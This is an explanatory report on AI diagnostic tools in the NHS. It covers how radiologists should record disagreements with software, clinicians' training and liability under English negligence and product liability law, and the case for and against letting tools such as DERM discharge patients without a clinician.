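Suppose a GP sends a 62-year-old former smoker with a persistent cough for a chest X-ray. The AI tool marks the image as normal. The radiologist, who read the image without the AI result, has noticed a faint shadow near the centre of the chest and isn't sure what it is.

Under the current guidance, she would proceed roughly as follows:

1. She notes her own opinion before opening the AI result.
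2. She checks what "normal" covers. A tool that looks only for certain abnormalities will pass an image that shows a different one. The Royal College of Radiologists gives the example of software that cannot detect nodules next to the mediastinum, the central part of the chest. If this tool has that weakness, its all-clear means little here.
3. She compares the image with earlier X-rays and the GP's account of the symptoms.
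4. She makes the decision, in this case to recommend a CT scan, and records why she disagreed with the software.
5. If the scan shows cancer, she takes the case to the department's learning meeting and reports the miss, because the software's result could have delayed the diagnosis.

If she instead decides that the software is right, she should write down what changed her mind. An X-ray from five years ago with the same shadow is a good reason, but the AI result alone is a poor one, because her doubt may be the only thing protecting the patient if the tool is wrong. In the Nottingham experiment, NHS readers found far fewer of the cancers that the software had missed when they could see that it had not marked them.

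In the reverse case, the software marks a nodule in the lower right lung, and the radiologist sees nothing of concern. She looks again at the marked area, decides it is the shadow of a nipple, and finds the same shadow on an X-ray from 2023. She reports the new X-ray as normal.

These entries would meet NHS Resolution's request in both cases:

| Entry | AI normal, radiologist doubtful | AI abnormal, radiologist unconcerned |
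|---|---|---|
| Software | Product, version and time of result | Product, version and time of result |
| AI result | No abnormality | Nodule, lower right lung |
| First opinion | Faint central shadow, uncertain | Normal |
| Reason for overriding | New since 2023; tool unreliable in this area | Nipple shadow, unchanged since 2023 |
| Decision | CT scan recommended | No further tests |
| Follow-up | Compare the scan with the AI result | Include in a later audit of dismissed flags |

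The hospital's computer could fill in the first two rows. The finding and the recommendation belong in the report to the GP, as they would without AI. The guidance also leaves open whether that report should mention the software. In the second case there is a good argument for mentioning it, because a colleague who later sees the mark on the image will want to know why the radiologist dismissed it.

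NHS Resolution asks for reasons both when a radiologist orders a CT scan although the AI flagged nothing and when she dismisses a flag, but dismissing a flag carries more risk. A CT scan will probably show whether she or the software was right. Dismissing a flag ends the investigation, so if she is wrong, the mistake may go unnoticed until the patient gets sicker. She can't send every flagged patient for a scan, since many flags are false alarms, as LungIMPACT showed. But "disagree with AI" is not enough reason to dismiss one. She should identify what the software marked and explain why it is harmless.

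### What the guidance leaves out

#### How much weight to give a better reader

The Royal College of Physicians wants doctors to choose whether to agree with an AI tool, and the GMC wants them to use their judgement. Neither explains what good judgement involves when the tool is usually more accurate than the doctor.

NHS Resolution lists three questions that could arise in a claim. Did the clinician rely on the AI appropriately or fail to apply their own judgement? Did they use it in line with guidance, training and its regulatory approval? Did anyone disregard its known limitations? All three are mainly about trusting or using the software too readily. None covers a clinician wrongly rejecting a correct result, although readers in the London arbitration study overruled the tool's flags on 93 women who had cancer.

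A rule would be difficult to write, as the doubtful X-ray shows. Suppose the radiologist puts the chance of cancer at 5%. If the tool detects 90% of cancers and clears 80% of people without cancer, its all-clear should reduce her estimate to about 0.7%, and she might reasonably drop the matter. But a shadow that is faint to her may also be faint to the software. If the tool detects only half of cancers like this one, the chance is still about 3%, which may well justify a scan. (All these figures are illustrative.)

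To decide how much weight to give an AI tool's result, a radiologist needs to know the tool's sensitivity for cases that radiologists find doubtful. The Royal College of Radiologists wants suppliers to provide overall sensitivity and specificity with each result. These figures help, but they don't show how sensitive the tool is in doubtful cases. Hospitals could calculate that by recording radiologists' first opinions and the later diagnoses.

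The clearest instructions on how much weight to give an AI result are in research protocols, such as the MASAI trial's rule on recalling women with the highest AI scores. But radiologists in that trial often overrode the rule, so radiologists may rely on their own reading of an image even when there is a written rule.

#### Time and second opinions

No organisation has set a minimum time for checking an AI result or a maximum number of images per session. The radiologists' draft includes a standard that AI must not add to their burden. Yet a radiologist who follows all the advice will interpret the image, open the AI result, look again at any disputed area and record a reason. To avoid adding work overall, AI has to save time elsewhere, for example by drafting part of the report.

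Rules on second opinions exist mainly in screening, where disagreements between readers go to arbitration. For fracture software, NICE expects each hospital to have its own protocol for disagreements. A radiologist who disagrees with a chest X-ray tool can ask a colleague but generally doesn't have to. A hospital could require a second reader whenever someone dismisses a high-confidence flag for possible lung cancer, which seems a more useful safeguard than a general reminder to take care. It could use silent testing before launch to estimate how many such cases to expect.

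### Are clinicians prepared?

The Royal College of Physicians asked its members about confidence and training in June 2025:

- 8% were very confident in using AI tools in their clinical role, and 31% were somewhat confident.
- 24% were not at all confident, and 15% were somewhat unconfident.
- 79% said they needed training in clinical AI tools.
- 6% said they had access to training, 66% had none and 28% didn't know.

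Respondents were evenly split, with 39% confident and 39% lacking confidence. It is more worrying that 79% wanted training but only 6% knew they could get it, because NHS Resolution and the Royal College of Radiologists both assume that hospitals will train staff. This was a snapshot survey of physicians, most of whom don't report scans for a living, so radiologists and screening readers may be better prepared.

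Research for the GMC is more positive. The GMC's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* reports that doctors who had used AI in the previous year recognised its risks but felt confident in managing them. The findings are compatible, since people who already use a tool are likely to be more comfortable with it than colleagues who don't. The research also used in-depth interviews, which can't show how common a view is. Nor does the doctors' confidence show that they manage the risks well, since even the experienced readers in Nottingham were misled by the software.

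In a separate GMC survey of 1,000 doctors, 29% had used at least one AI system at work in the previous year, according to Pulse Today's *Doctors increasingly using AI and seeing benefits, finds GMC report*. The survey counted systems with no role in diagnosis. Clinical Services Journal's *Doctors using AI share thoughts on its growing use in medicine* reports that some of the doctors the GMC's researchers interviewed looked to regulators for more guidance as the systems become more sophisticated.

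Fear of blame may also affect how clinicians respond to AI. In a survey by the RCGP and the Nuffield Trust, professional liability was the most common concern, raised by 89% of GPs who didn't use AI and 80% of those who did. *AI in the NHS must support doctors* (Nazem, 2026) describes research by MDDUS, a defence organisation for doctors and dentists, that found similar worries about extra workload and responsibility for AI errors. A worried clinician might override the AI too rarely, to have the software's support, or order extra tests to be safe. The surveys don't show which is more common.

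### Is a duty to check practical at high volume?

Medical Protection, another defence organisation, argues that clinicians should not have to answer for risks they cannot realistically manage, according to Healthcare Management's *'L-plate' style staged authorisations recommended for AI healthcare*. It is easy to publish a general duty to check every result, but the radiologist who has to perform it may have a long list of X-rays and no control over which software the hospital bought or how well anyone monitors it. Medical Protection's *Closing the AI liability gap* (2026) also cites a white paper on how clinicians could be exposed when AI influences their decisions.

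Recording reasons could by itself take radiologists thousands of hours a year, on a rough calculation. The NHS takes about 7 million chest X-rays a year, and AI supports around a third of them in England. If a radiologist spent 15 seconds writing a reason for each of about 2.3 million X-rays, the total would be about 9,700 hours a year. Recording reasons only for disagreements, at the 30% rate in LungIMPACT, would cut this to about 2,900 hours. Other tools will produce more or fewer disagreements, but the difference is large enough that NHS Resolution should clarify which cases need a written reason.

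In the GEMINI study in Aberdeen, six short reasons, such as "no notable change since the previous mammogram", covered 97% of the AI flags that senior readers dismissed. A radiologist could save more time by choosing from a similar list with one click and typing only when none of the options fitted. However, clicking may become a habit, and a record that shows "benign" 50 times in a morning is weak evidence that anyone looked carefully. Occasional audits of those cases would help to show whether the reasons were sound.

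The National Commission replies to the wider objection that clearer contracts between manufacturers and hospitals could keep frontline staff from being "left carrying the full weight" of what happens after installation, according to HTN. Such contracts would help with problems such as a faulty update, which no individual image reader could be expected to prevent. They would not give radiologists more time with each image unless hospitals also planned reading lists around the checks they expect radiologists to make.

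The Royal College of Physicians warns against assuming that human oversight will always catch an AI system's errors. Errors are hardest to catch when the clinician and the software agree, because there is no disagreement to record or explain. A hospital can find these errors only by following up patients whom both had cleared.

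## Who is responsible when an AI-assisted diagnosis is wrong?

If a wrong AI-assisted diagnosis harms a patient in an NHS hospital, the patient would normally claim against the NHS trust, and NHS Resolution would handle the claim. The trust cannot avoid liability by blaming the software, though it may recover some of any compensation from the supplier. English courts have not yet settled how negligence law applies to these tools, so lawyers predict the outcome from older cases about human errors. Under those cases, the patient may receive nothing if the software was wrong but everybody acted reasonably in relying on it.

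### The test for negligence

To win a clinical negligence claim, a patient must prove that a clinician or hospital owed a duty of care, that the care fell below the required standard, and that this failure caused the harm. Hospitals rarely dispute that they owe the duty.

The standard comes mainly from two cases. In Bolam (1957), doctors gave a man electroconvulsive therapy without a relaxant drug or restraint, and he was severely injured. He lost his case because a responsible body of medical opinion accepted this practice. In Bolitho (1997), the House of Lords, then the highest court, ruled that such an opinion must also withstand logical analysis. A judge can therefore reject a common practice that makes no sense, but cannot find a doctor negligent merely because other doctors would have acted differently.

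The cervical screening case Penney v East Kent Health Authority shows how judges apply this to people who read images or slides. The court first decided what signs were visible on each slide. The court then considered whether a reasonably careful screener could have missed these signs, or could have seen them and still called the slide normal. A missed cancer is not proof of negligence, because some cancers are too faint for a careful reader to find.

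Bolitho also shows how a claim can fail on causation. A doctor did not come when a nurse called her to a two-year-old boy with breathing difficulties, and he suffered brain damage. The hospital accepted that her absence was negligent. But she said she would not have put a tube into his airway even if she had come, and the court accepted that a responsible doctor could have made that choice. A woman whose first reader carelessly cleared her mammogram could face a similar difficulty, because she would need to show that the arbitrators would or should have recalled her.

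A patient whose cancer is diagnosed late may not be able to claim compensation for a reduced chance of survival. In Gregg v Scott (2005), a GP wrongly told a man that a cancerous lump was harmless, and the delay cut his estimated chance of long-term survival from 42% to 25%. The House of Lords rejected his claim by three votes to two, because he would probably not have survived long term even with a prompt referral. A patient can still claim for harm that a delay probably caused, such as more extensive surgery.

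### The Taskforce's legal statement

The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group chaired by the senior judge Sir Geoffrey Vos, published its Legal Statement on Liability for AI Harms in July 2026. It concluded that the ordinary law of contract and negligence can deal with most harm from AI. The statement is not binding, but Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) predicts that judges will consider it and find it persuasive. Tom Whittaker's *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* says courts have often cited the Taskforce's earlier statements on digital assets. Whittaker advised on the new statement, so he is not a neutral judge of its quality.

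In the Taskforce's view, AI has no legal personality, so a patient cannot sue the software, and a hospital cannot be vicariously liable for the software as it would be for an employee. The patient has to identify a person or organisation that was at fault or was responsible for the care.

### Four kinds of error

#### Following wrong advice

Suppose software marks a chest X-ray as normal, the radiologist agrees, and the patient turns out to have lung cancer. Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2025) suggests that the clinician would probably be liable if they had not taken reasonable steps to check the result. A radiologist who examined the image carefully and missed a shadow that many colleagues would also have missed has a good defence, whether or not they used AI.

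NICE's endorsement of a tool helps the defence of a clinician who relied on it. Amelie Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, argues that relying on an endorsed tool is reasonable on the face of it. The defence is weaker if the clinician used the tool outside its intended purpose or ignored symptoms and test results that contradicted it.

The court may find it harder to decide whether to compare the radiologist with colleagues who read alone or with colleagues who could see the AI result. The Nottingham experiment suggests that this choice matters, because NHS readers overlooked more of the cancers the software had missed when they could see its marks. A hospital could argue that an ordinary competent reader using the software would have missed the cancer too. The patient could reply that a mistake can be common without being a practice that responsible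 doctors would defend. The patient's argument seems stronger, because the professional guidance already warns readers not to defer to the software.

#### Overriding right advice

If the decisions to overrule the tool's flags in the London arbitration study had determined patients' care, many of the women with cancer would have struggled to prove negligence. This is because the tool had often marked the wrong place, and many of the other cancers were probably too faint for a careful reader to identify.

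A correct mark would still help a patient's case, because it shows that the reader was alerted to the right place. The reader's recorded reason for dismissing it then matters a great deal. For example, an expert witness can check "unchanged since 2023" against the earlier image.

An American experiment described by Penn State suggests that how a radiologist uses AI can affect whether they are blamed for an error. Mock jurors judged a radiologist who missed a brain bleed that AI had flagged. Nearly 75% found a breach of duty when the radiologist had read the scan once, compared with 53% when the radiologist had read it before and after seeing the AI result. English clinical negligence trials have a judge and no jury, so these percentages do not apply there. But if radiologists expect blame for disagreeing with software, they may order unnecessary tests to protect themselves.

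#### Not using an available tool

Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* reports the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce's example of a radiologist who fails to use an AI system that is "extremely effective at identifying cancerous tumours" and available at a reasonable cost. Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026) says the radiologist might face criticism, especially if the decision not to use the system could not withstand logical analysis.

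Judges have previously rejected doctors' reasons for not investigating. In Marriott v West Midlands Health Authority, a GP did not send a man with a head injury back to hospital. An expert supported the GP, but the court found this negligent because the small risk of a very serious outcome made a referral the only sensible choice.

The example does not fit most NHS radiologists well, since they do not buy their own software. A claim would more naturally concern the trust's decision not to buy it. That decision is easy to defend at present for chest X-rays and breast screening, because NICE recommends chest X-ray AI only for research and the UK National Screening Committee considers the breast screening evidence insufficient. It might be harder to defend for a stroke unit, because almost all English stroke units already had AI when NICE assessed the tools, though NICE permits their use and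 does not require it.

Imaging offers an unusual way to test causation in these claims, because an expert can run the software on the stored scan and see whether it flags the disease. Mandagere (2026) reports in *You could be liable for not using AI* that the Taskforce expects experimental evidence to fill some gaps of this kind. The patient would still need to show that a flag would have changed the clinician's decision.

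#### Using a tool without understanding it

Clyde & Co explain that a professional who does not understand an AI tool well enough may be unable to show that they used it with reasonable care. For example, a radiologist who is unsure about a shadow near the centre of the chest might be reassured by the software's all-clear, unaware that it cannot detect nodules there. The case for negligence would be strong if the manufacturer's instructions described this weakness.

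A patient is not entitled to compensation just because the radiologist misunderstood the software. If the radiologist would have cleared the X-ray anyway, the misunderstanding made no difference to the diagnosis. The trust may also be more at fault than the radiologist, particularly if it installed the software without training anyone to use it.

### Must a doctor follow a tool that is usually more accurate?

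Berz, who teaches and researches law at Oxford, argues that better average accuracy does not by itself create a duty to use a tool or follow its advice. One reason is that a tool can outperform the average doctor without outperforming the doctor in question. Another is that a tool with good average results can still do worse for a minority of patients.

Her conditions can be set out as follows:

| The doctor | When |
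|---|---|
| May rely on AI | It has regulatory approval, suits the patient and the task, and the patient has given any consent required |
| Must use it, or explain why not | A body such as NICE also recommends it, and the doctor can find out what it is for, what data it was built on and where it fails |
| Must engage with its result, or explain a departure | In addition, the doctor can understand in clinical terms why it produced that result |
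| Must not rely on it | It lacks approval or is outside its intended use, or its result conflicts with other evidence and the doctor has not investigated |

Under this scheme, a doctor who rejects a recommended tool needs a better reason than unease, such as evidence that it performs badly on similar patients. Berz also thinks that in life-threatening cases, a doctor may be obliged to do further tests if there is no discernible reason for the tool's result.

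Berz's reliance on NICE fits existing practice, because courts already treat its guidance as evidence of what responsible doctors do. Her condition that doctors must understand each result is more debatable. Earlier experiments showed that heatmaps and similar explanations can mislead, and a tool that reduces deaths in a large trial might deserve trust even if nobody can explain its individual results. Doctors prescribe drugs without knowing every detail of how they work. Berz answers that drugs have passed clear standards of safety and effectiveness that AI testing does not yet match. That argument will weaken if trials such as EDITH produce good evidence.

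Berz would be slower to impose a duty to use AI than the Taskforce, whose radiologist example mentions only effectiveness and cost. The difference has little practical effect today. NICE's guidance allows hospitals to use stroke, fracture and skin tools while evidence accumulates, which is a weak basis for claiming that every doctor must use them.

### The hospital's position

An NHS trust is vicariously liable for its employees' negligence, including careless use of AI. It also owes patients a non-delegable duty, so it remains responsible for their care even when it gives a task to someone else. According to Mandagere, the Taskforce applied this duty to a trust that buys an AI diagnostic tool. Diagnosis is part of the care the trust has undertaken to provide, so the trust cannot defend itself by arguing that the developer caused the defect.

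In *New world order*, David Locke describes a case in which a trust sends a mammogram to an outside company, whose AI wrongly clears it. The trust might blame the company, and the company might blame the developer. If trust staff had checked the result and missed the cancer, the patient could base a claim on their error. If nobody had checked, the patient could rely on the trust's non-delegable duty.

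Lawyers disagree about what happens when no person was careless. Mishcon de Reya report the Taskforce's view that an organisation with a non-delegable duty is likely to be liable even if it was not negligent in allowing the AI to be used. If a clinician reasonably relies on a wrong result, Clyde & Co expect the defendant to argue that the claim fails because there was no breach of duty.

Locke's solution, which no court has yet adopted, is to judge the software's reading as if a radiologist had made it. The trust would be liable if every competent radiologist would have seen the cancer, however carefully it had chosen the tool, but not if a competent radiologist could have missed it. This seems fair, because patients would keep the same protection when a hospital replaces a person with software. The rule would matter most for the odd errors that software makes and people rarely do.

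#### Who pays

NHS Resolution's *guidance on scheme coverage and liability issues* confirms that its existing schemes cover negligence claims involving AI. They also cover research in which a member trust diagnoses or treats NHS patients, which should include screening in the EDITH trial. They still apply if staff use AI in ways the trust has not approved, provided the staff are treating NHS patients as part of their job. The schemes do not pay to defend criminal charges of gross negligence.

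An NHS hospital doctor would not normally pay the patient's compensation, but could still face a GMC investigation, an inquest or disciplinary action. Clinicians in private practice need their own insurance or indemnity.

NHS Resolution expects far more claims against NHS organisations than against AI companies. It wants trusts to sign contracts that require the manufacturer to carry suitable indemnity cover and give the trust a clear way to recover its losses. The law firm Kennedys warns that without such a contract, a trust may have to prove that the supplier was negligent or broke the agreement.

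The wording of the supplier's contract can greatly affect how much the NHS pays. If a court awards a patient £500,000 and the contract caps the supplier's liability at £100,000, the NHS could have to pay the other £400,000 (the figures are illustrative). An indemnity may also be worthless if the supplier has no insurance and goes bankrupt, as one supplier to the AI Diagnostic Fund did.

A trust can also seek a contribution under the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978, but only from someone liable to the patient for the same harm. The Taskforce thinks a developer may owe patients a duty if it knew, or should have known, that its tool was likely to make harmful errors that radiologists would find hard to detect. Missed cancers could be such errors, since radiologists have little reason to look again where the software has marked nothing.

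#### When evidence is missing

AI can make it difficult to work out what went wrong, especially if the hospital did not keep the tool's result or record which version it used. Courts can view the patient's evidence more generously if the defendant should have collected the missing information. In Keefe v Isle of Man Steam Packet Company, an employer had failed to measure noise levels at work. The Court of Appeal therefore looked favourably on the evidence of a worker who said noise had damaged his hearing.

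Courts do not always draw a conclusion against a defendant whose records are missing. In Shawe-Lincoln v Neelakandan, the judge declined to do so over an absent call log because the defendant had no duty to keep it. The clearer the guidance that hospitals should record AI results, the harder it will be for them to benefit from having no record.

### Why product liability law fits software poorly

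The Consumer Protection Act 1987 lets people claim for injuries from a defective product without proving that the manufacturer was careless. They have to show that the product was less safe than people are entitled to expect and that the defect caused the injury. Not having to prove carelessness would suit many patients, who have no access to a developer's training data or internal tests.

It is unclear whether diagnostic software counts as a product under the Act. The Act covers "any goods or electricity", and its examples of goods include crops, ships and vehicles, according to Marks & Clerk's *Law Commission Consulting On Changes To Product Liability Law* (2026). The Taskforce thinks software alone is unlikely to qualify. An algorithm built into an X-ray machine might therefore come under the Act, while the same algorithm supplied over the internet probably would not.

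Even if the definition changed, one missed cancer would not prove a defect, because every diagnostic tool misses some disease. The patient might need to show that the tool missed more than it should have, or failed on a type of image it was meant to handle. A manufacturer also has a defence if scientific knowledge at the time could not have revealed the defect.

The Law Commission, which recommends changes to the law of England and Wales, is reviewing the Act. Its consultation opened on 8 October 2026 and closes on 14 January 2027, according to the Law Commission's *Product liability*. It provisionally proposes to:

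- treat software and AI systems as products, however the supplier delivers them
- help claimants in cases where evidence is exceptionally difficult to obtain
- extend the final deadline for claims from 10 years to 25 when an injury takes a long time to appear

Mondaq's *Will Great Britain Follow The EU With Reform Of Product Liability Law?* explains that, under the second proposal, the defendant could either accept the alleged defect, with damages starting at 50% of the full amount, or try to disprove a presumption that the product was defective. This could help a patient whose case depends on the inner workings of a commercial model.

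The Law Commission expects to publish its final report in late 2027, and the government would then decide whether to legislate. The law in Northern Ireland will change sooner, because it must adopt the EU's new product liability rules by 9 December 2026. Those rules treat software as a product, but only if it goes on the market or into service after that date, according to Legal 500's *Your Software Is About To Become A "Product"* (2026). A patient in Belfast could then have a claim against the maker of a new fracture tool that a patient in Birmingham would not have. The fracture software already used in Northern Ireland's hospitals may fall outside the rules.

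### Are clinicians a "liability sink"?

A liability sink is a person who takes the legal blame for a system that other people designed and control. The defence organisation Medical Protection argued in *"Widening gulf" between AI and the law* (June 2026) that current law could put clinicians in this position. Patients cannot easily use product liability law against AI companies, so they are likely to bring negligence claims against the NHS or private clinicians, even if defective software caused the harm. Medical Protection wants Parliament to define AI systems clearly as products.

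The argument is strongest for private doctors, who arrange their own cover. In NHS hospitals, the cost falls mainly on taxpayers, as Medical Protection acknowledges. Medical Protection supports doctors facing claims, so it has an interest in manufacturers paying more. But the proposal would also help the NHS. If a developer were liable to the patient for a defective product, a trust could seek a contribution from the developer without proving that it was careless.

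The National Commission accepted in September 2026 that clinicians could become a "liability sink", held responsible for errors that originate in AI tools. It recommends that manufacturers, healthcare providers, professionals and regulators share responsibility, each with distinct duties, and that clearer contracts support this. HTN reports that the Commission also wants the Department of Health and Social Care to bring together health organisations from across the UK to ensure that patients can get redress.

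Healthcare Management reported that Medical Protection welcomed the National Commission's recognition of the problem but was disappointed that it made no specific recommendations on product liability. The criticism is partly fair, because a contract between a trust and a supplier can decide which of them bears the cost but does not give the patient a claim against the supplier under the 1987 Act. However, the Law Commission had already begun its review, which may explain why the National Commission made no specific recommendations.

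The Taskforce sees no need for a special liability regime for AI, according to SCL's *UKJT says English law already has the tools to address AI harms* (2026). Its draft statement said that an AI system should not complicate a product liability claim. APIL, which represents personal injury lawyers, objected that this was misleading and expects that even identifying the right defendant will be difficult.

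Medical Protection and the Taskforce disagree less than they appear to, because a legal rule can be clear and still produce an unfair result. The Taskforce argues that courts can work out who is liable under existing law, and it recognises that pure software mostly falls outside the 1987 Act. Medical Protection objects that existing law puts too much of the cost on the people who use the software.

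Clearer contracts and the Commission's wording on redress might not help a patient when the AI was wrong but nobody fell below a reasonable standard. The Commission wants redress for people whose care falls below what they could reasonably expect, which is close to the existing negligence test. Berz suggests that no-fault compensation schemes could be considered for defined areas of medicine if it proves impractical to establish who caused the harm.

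## Could an AI tool decide without a clinician?

In parts of NHS dermatology, an AI tool called DERM can already discharge patients with benign skin lesions from the urgent cancer pathway before any doctor has seen their photographs. It is going live at all 18 NHS trusts in the South East of England from autumn 2026. The government's guidance on radiation law rules out the same arrangement for X-rays, CT scans and mammograms. The argument for removing the clinician is stronger when software clears people who are probably healthy than when it decides who needs further tests.

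### Skin patients whom no doctor sees

The South East rollout will last three years and cover a further 9 million people, according to *NHS South East rolls out skin cancer AI that discharges patients alone* (Stanciuc, 2026). Twenty-five English trusts already use DERM, and in some of them a clinician checks its all-clears. According to Skin Analytics (2026), Northern Ireland has also approved its use without a clinician.

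NHS England recommends these safeguards:

1. The patient receives information and gives consent before the software analyses any image.
2. If DERM classes the lesion as benign, the patient gets the result with advice to keep watching the lesion and to seek help if it changes.
3. If DERM suspects cancer or pre-cancer, a dermatologist reviews the case and decides what to do.
4. A clinician checks the result for every patient with black or brown skin. Skin Analytics puts this at 2–4% of patients, whom its platform can send to a clinician automatically.
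5. A new site considers having a clinician check all results at first, and moves to AI alone once it has "local confidence". NHS England does not define how much evidence that takes.

According to Skin Analytics' *Chelsea and Westminster Hospital NHS FT pioneers autonomous AI dermatology*, NHS England also requires AI that works alone to have a high class of device certificate, either Class III under the European CE mark or Class IIa under the British equivalent.

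The largest recent results come from two hospital sites that managed 8,391 patients this way. HealthDay's *EADV* (2026) reports that 86% consented to an automated decision. The software alone discharged 31% of patients at one site and 25% at the other, and dermatologists looking at photographs discharged about another quarter at each. The researchers estimate that the service saved 2,851 clinician hours compared with face-to-face appointments. The many hospitals where dermatologists already review photographs would save less time. Missed cancers were rare, though follow-up was limited.

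Skin Analytics' own monitoring suggests that DERM finds about 98% of skin cancers and "rules out skin cancer 99.5% of the time". The second figure appears to mean that 995 of every 1,000 patients it clears are free of cancer. About 940 of every 1,000 people referred are free of cancer anyway, so this is less impressive than it sounds. The company expects the South East rollout to free about 27,000 appointments a year. If each one represents a discharged patient, an error rate of 0.5% would mean about 135 people a year going home with skin cancer, some of whom dermatologists would also have missed.

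In an evaluation by NIHR ARC KSS, a research partnership in south-east England, dermatologists overturned 754 (36%) of the discharges that DERM proposed. Seven of those patients had cancer, mostly low-risk basal cell carcinomas. Hospital dermatologists later discharged 307 of the 754. The human check therefore kept over 100 patients on the pathway for each cancer it caught, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how long other patients are waiting.

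In June 2026, Skin Analytics (2026) announced DERM Zero, a version certified to assess lesions from ordinary smartphone photographs, which could take the tool beyond hospitals to GP surgeries and pharmacies.

### Normal chest X-rays

Software could also sign off X-rays that show nothing wrong. The Lithuanian company Oxipit sells ChestLink, which has a European certificate for reporting normal chest X-rays without a radiologist. It issues a report only when its confidence level is very high, and Oxipit estimates that this could cover 15–40% of a hospital's daily reporting. Before a hospital starts using ChestLink, Oxipit runs it on the hospital's past X-rays to see how many it could safely clear. AuntMinnieEurope's *Oxipit secures Lithuanian ChestLink contract* describes its use in a Kaunas clinic that does health checks on drivers and employees, most of whose X-rays should be normal.

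In *AI Triage of Normal Chest Radiographs*, Storey, Chung and colleagues (2026) ran another commercial tool at five NHS hospital sites without acting on its results. The tool classed 20% of X-rays as normal. After experts reviewed the disagreements, 31 clinically significant misses remained, an estimated 0.05%. If that is a share of all the X-rays, the tool was wrong about roughly 0.25% of those it cleared, or 1 in 400. To judge the tool fairly, we would also need to know how often radiologists miss significant findings in similar X-rays.

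Radiation law is the main obstacle in Great Britain. The government's *Guidance to the Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations 2017*, updated in 2024, accepts software as an optional aid to interpreting images but states that it "cannot be used autonomously". The guidance is not binding, and only a court could settle what the regulations mean. But the NHS's *Complying with Ionising Radiation (Medical Exposure) Regulations* likewise says that only a trained person can be responsible for evaluating the image. The Care Quality Commission, which inspects health services, enforces the regulations in England. A device certificate does not override them, so a hospital that bought ChestLink would still need someone to read its normal X-rays.

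This rule does not apply to skin services or eye screening, because they use photographs, which involve no ionising radiation. Scotland's diabetic eye screening programme has used software since the early 2010s to clear photographs that show no disease, and in 2018 the US regulator authorised a tool that detects diabetic eye disease without a clinician interpreting the image. In breast screening, both MASAI in Sweden and EDITH in the NHS have at least one person read every mammogram.

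### The case for removing the clinician

The argument for letting an AI tool decide without a clinician has three premises: the tool is at least as accurate as one human reader, people who check its results remove some of its benefit, and there are too few specialists to check them all. If all three are true, patients might do better when the tool decides alone.

The first premise is well supported for mammograms, at least on old images. In AIMS, Google's tool found more cancers than the first reader, with slightly more false alarms. But breast screening relies on two readers and arbitration, so matching one reader is not enough. As the only reader, the tool would have cleared about 76 women whose cancers the services found, or 0.65 per 1,000 screened, though it also flagged some cancers that came to light only later. For skin, the studies NICE reviewed did not establish that DERM is as accurate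 as dermatologists.

The evidence that human checking removes some of an AI tool's benefit varies by specialty. In London, arbitrators rejected most of the tool's flags on cancers that were found later, so checking removed a possible benefit. In dermatology, checking found extra cancers but took up capacity.

Specialists are scarce. NHS England reports that 120,000 of the more than 650,000 people referred urgently for suspected skin cancer in 2023/24 did not have cancer confirmed or ruled out within the 28-day standard. AI that only assists a clinician may not help much with this. The Royal College of Radiologists' *Regulating the use of AI in healthcare* (2026) says that 56% of radiology departments report no effect on workload from AI and 37% report an increase. Supporters of autonomous AI could fairly argue that a tool saves little time if a person still has to do the whole task.

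A service could accept these premises and still let software clear only the patients with the lowest scores, leaving clinicians to decide every other case. DERM and ChestLink work roughly this way.

### The case for keeping one

The best-supported objection to letting an AI tool decide without a clinician is that human readers remove false alarms, as the London arbitrators did for most of the healthy women flagged. This is a strong reason to have people decide on recalls, but it does not apply to patients the software has cleared.

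Clinicians also have information that the tool lacks. Earlier mammograms help them mainly to dismiss false alarms, as in Aberdeen, but a patient's history matters more for all-clears. The British Institute of Radiology's *Clinical Evaluation* (2025) defines evaluation as assessing images in the context of the patient's history and examination. A GP's patient who is coughing blood may need a CT scan even if the X-ray looks normal, but software that analyses only the X-ray cannot take that symptom into account. In screening, the software misses less history because most people have no symptoms.

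Accuracy in small patient groups remains uncertain, as the AIMS figures on ethnicity show. NHS England reports that DERM performs about as well in people with black or brown skin as in other patients, but this finding is based on few cases. Skin Analytics notes that only 0.5% of UK skin cancers occur in Black and Asian patients. A human check helps only if clinicians diagnose these patients more accurately than the software does, which also needs testing.

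The last objection is that someone must answer for errors. Without a clinician, patients could usually still claim against the NHS trust, but they would lose a named professional who could explain the decision. The hospital would also lose a routine check on whether the tool was getting worse.

### Does approving a result in seconds count as human involvement?

The UK GDPR, the country's main data protection law, has its own test for automated decisions. The Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 rewrote that part of the law, and the change took effect in February 2026. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The law restricts such decisions when they are significant, meaning that they have a legal effect on someone or affect them in a similarly serious way. Discharging a person from a cancer pathway would almost certainly count as significant.

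The Act relaxed the rules for many automated decisions but kept tight limits on those that use health data. For a hospital, there are two realistic routes:

- the patient gives explicit consent
- the law requires or authorises the decision, and the use of the data is necessary for reasons of substantial public interest

NHS England recommends asking patients to consent to DERM as a way of involving them in their care, but a properly worded consent form could also satisfy the first route. The hospital must tell patients about the automated decision and let them comment on it, challenge it and ask for a person to intervene. A patient whom DERM has discharged should therefore be able to get a clinician to look at the photograph.

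The Act sets no minimum time for a human check. Anyone judging whether human involvement was meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision resulted from profiling, which includes automated analysis of a person's health. Ministers can add detail through regulations. The Information Commissioner's Office gave a fuller test in AI guidance that it wrote before the Act and later set out to update. Under that test, reviewers must weigh the software's recommendation rather than routinely approve it, consider other relevant information, and have the authority and competence to reject the recommendation.

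Suppose a dermatologist approves 200 benign results in half an hour, or one every nine seconds. If she opens each photograph, knows why the GP referred the patient and sometimes disagrees with the tool, her involvement may well be meaningful, because an expert can recognise many harmless lesions at a glance. If she sees only a list of names and clicks "approve all", her involvement is not meaningful, and the hospital would need a legal basis for automated decisions, as it would if no clinician were involved.

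The time clinicians spend on each case is useful evidence of whether they are making their own decisions, but how often they overrule the tool may be better evidence. Dermatologists who overturned 36% of DERM's discharges were clearly making their own decisions. A reviewer who never overturns anything might be working with an excellent tool or might not be checking its decisions, and planting test cases where the tool's decision is known to be wrong could show which.

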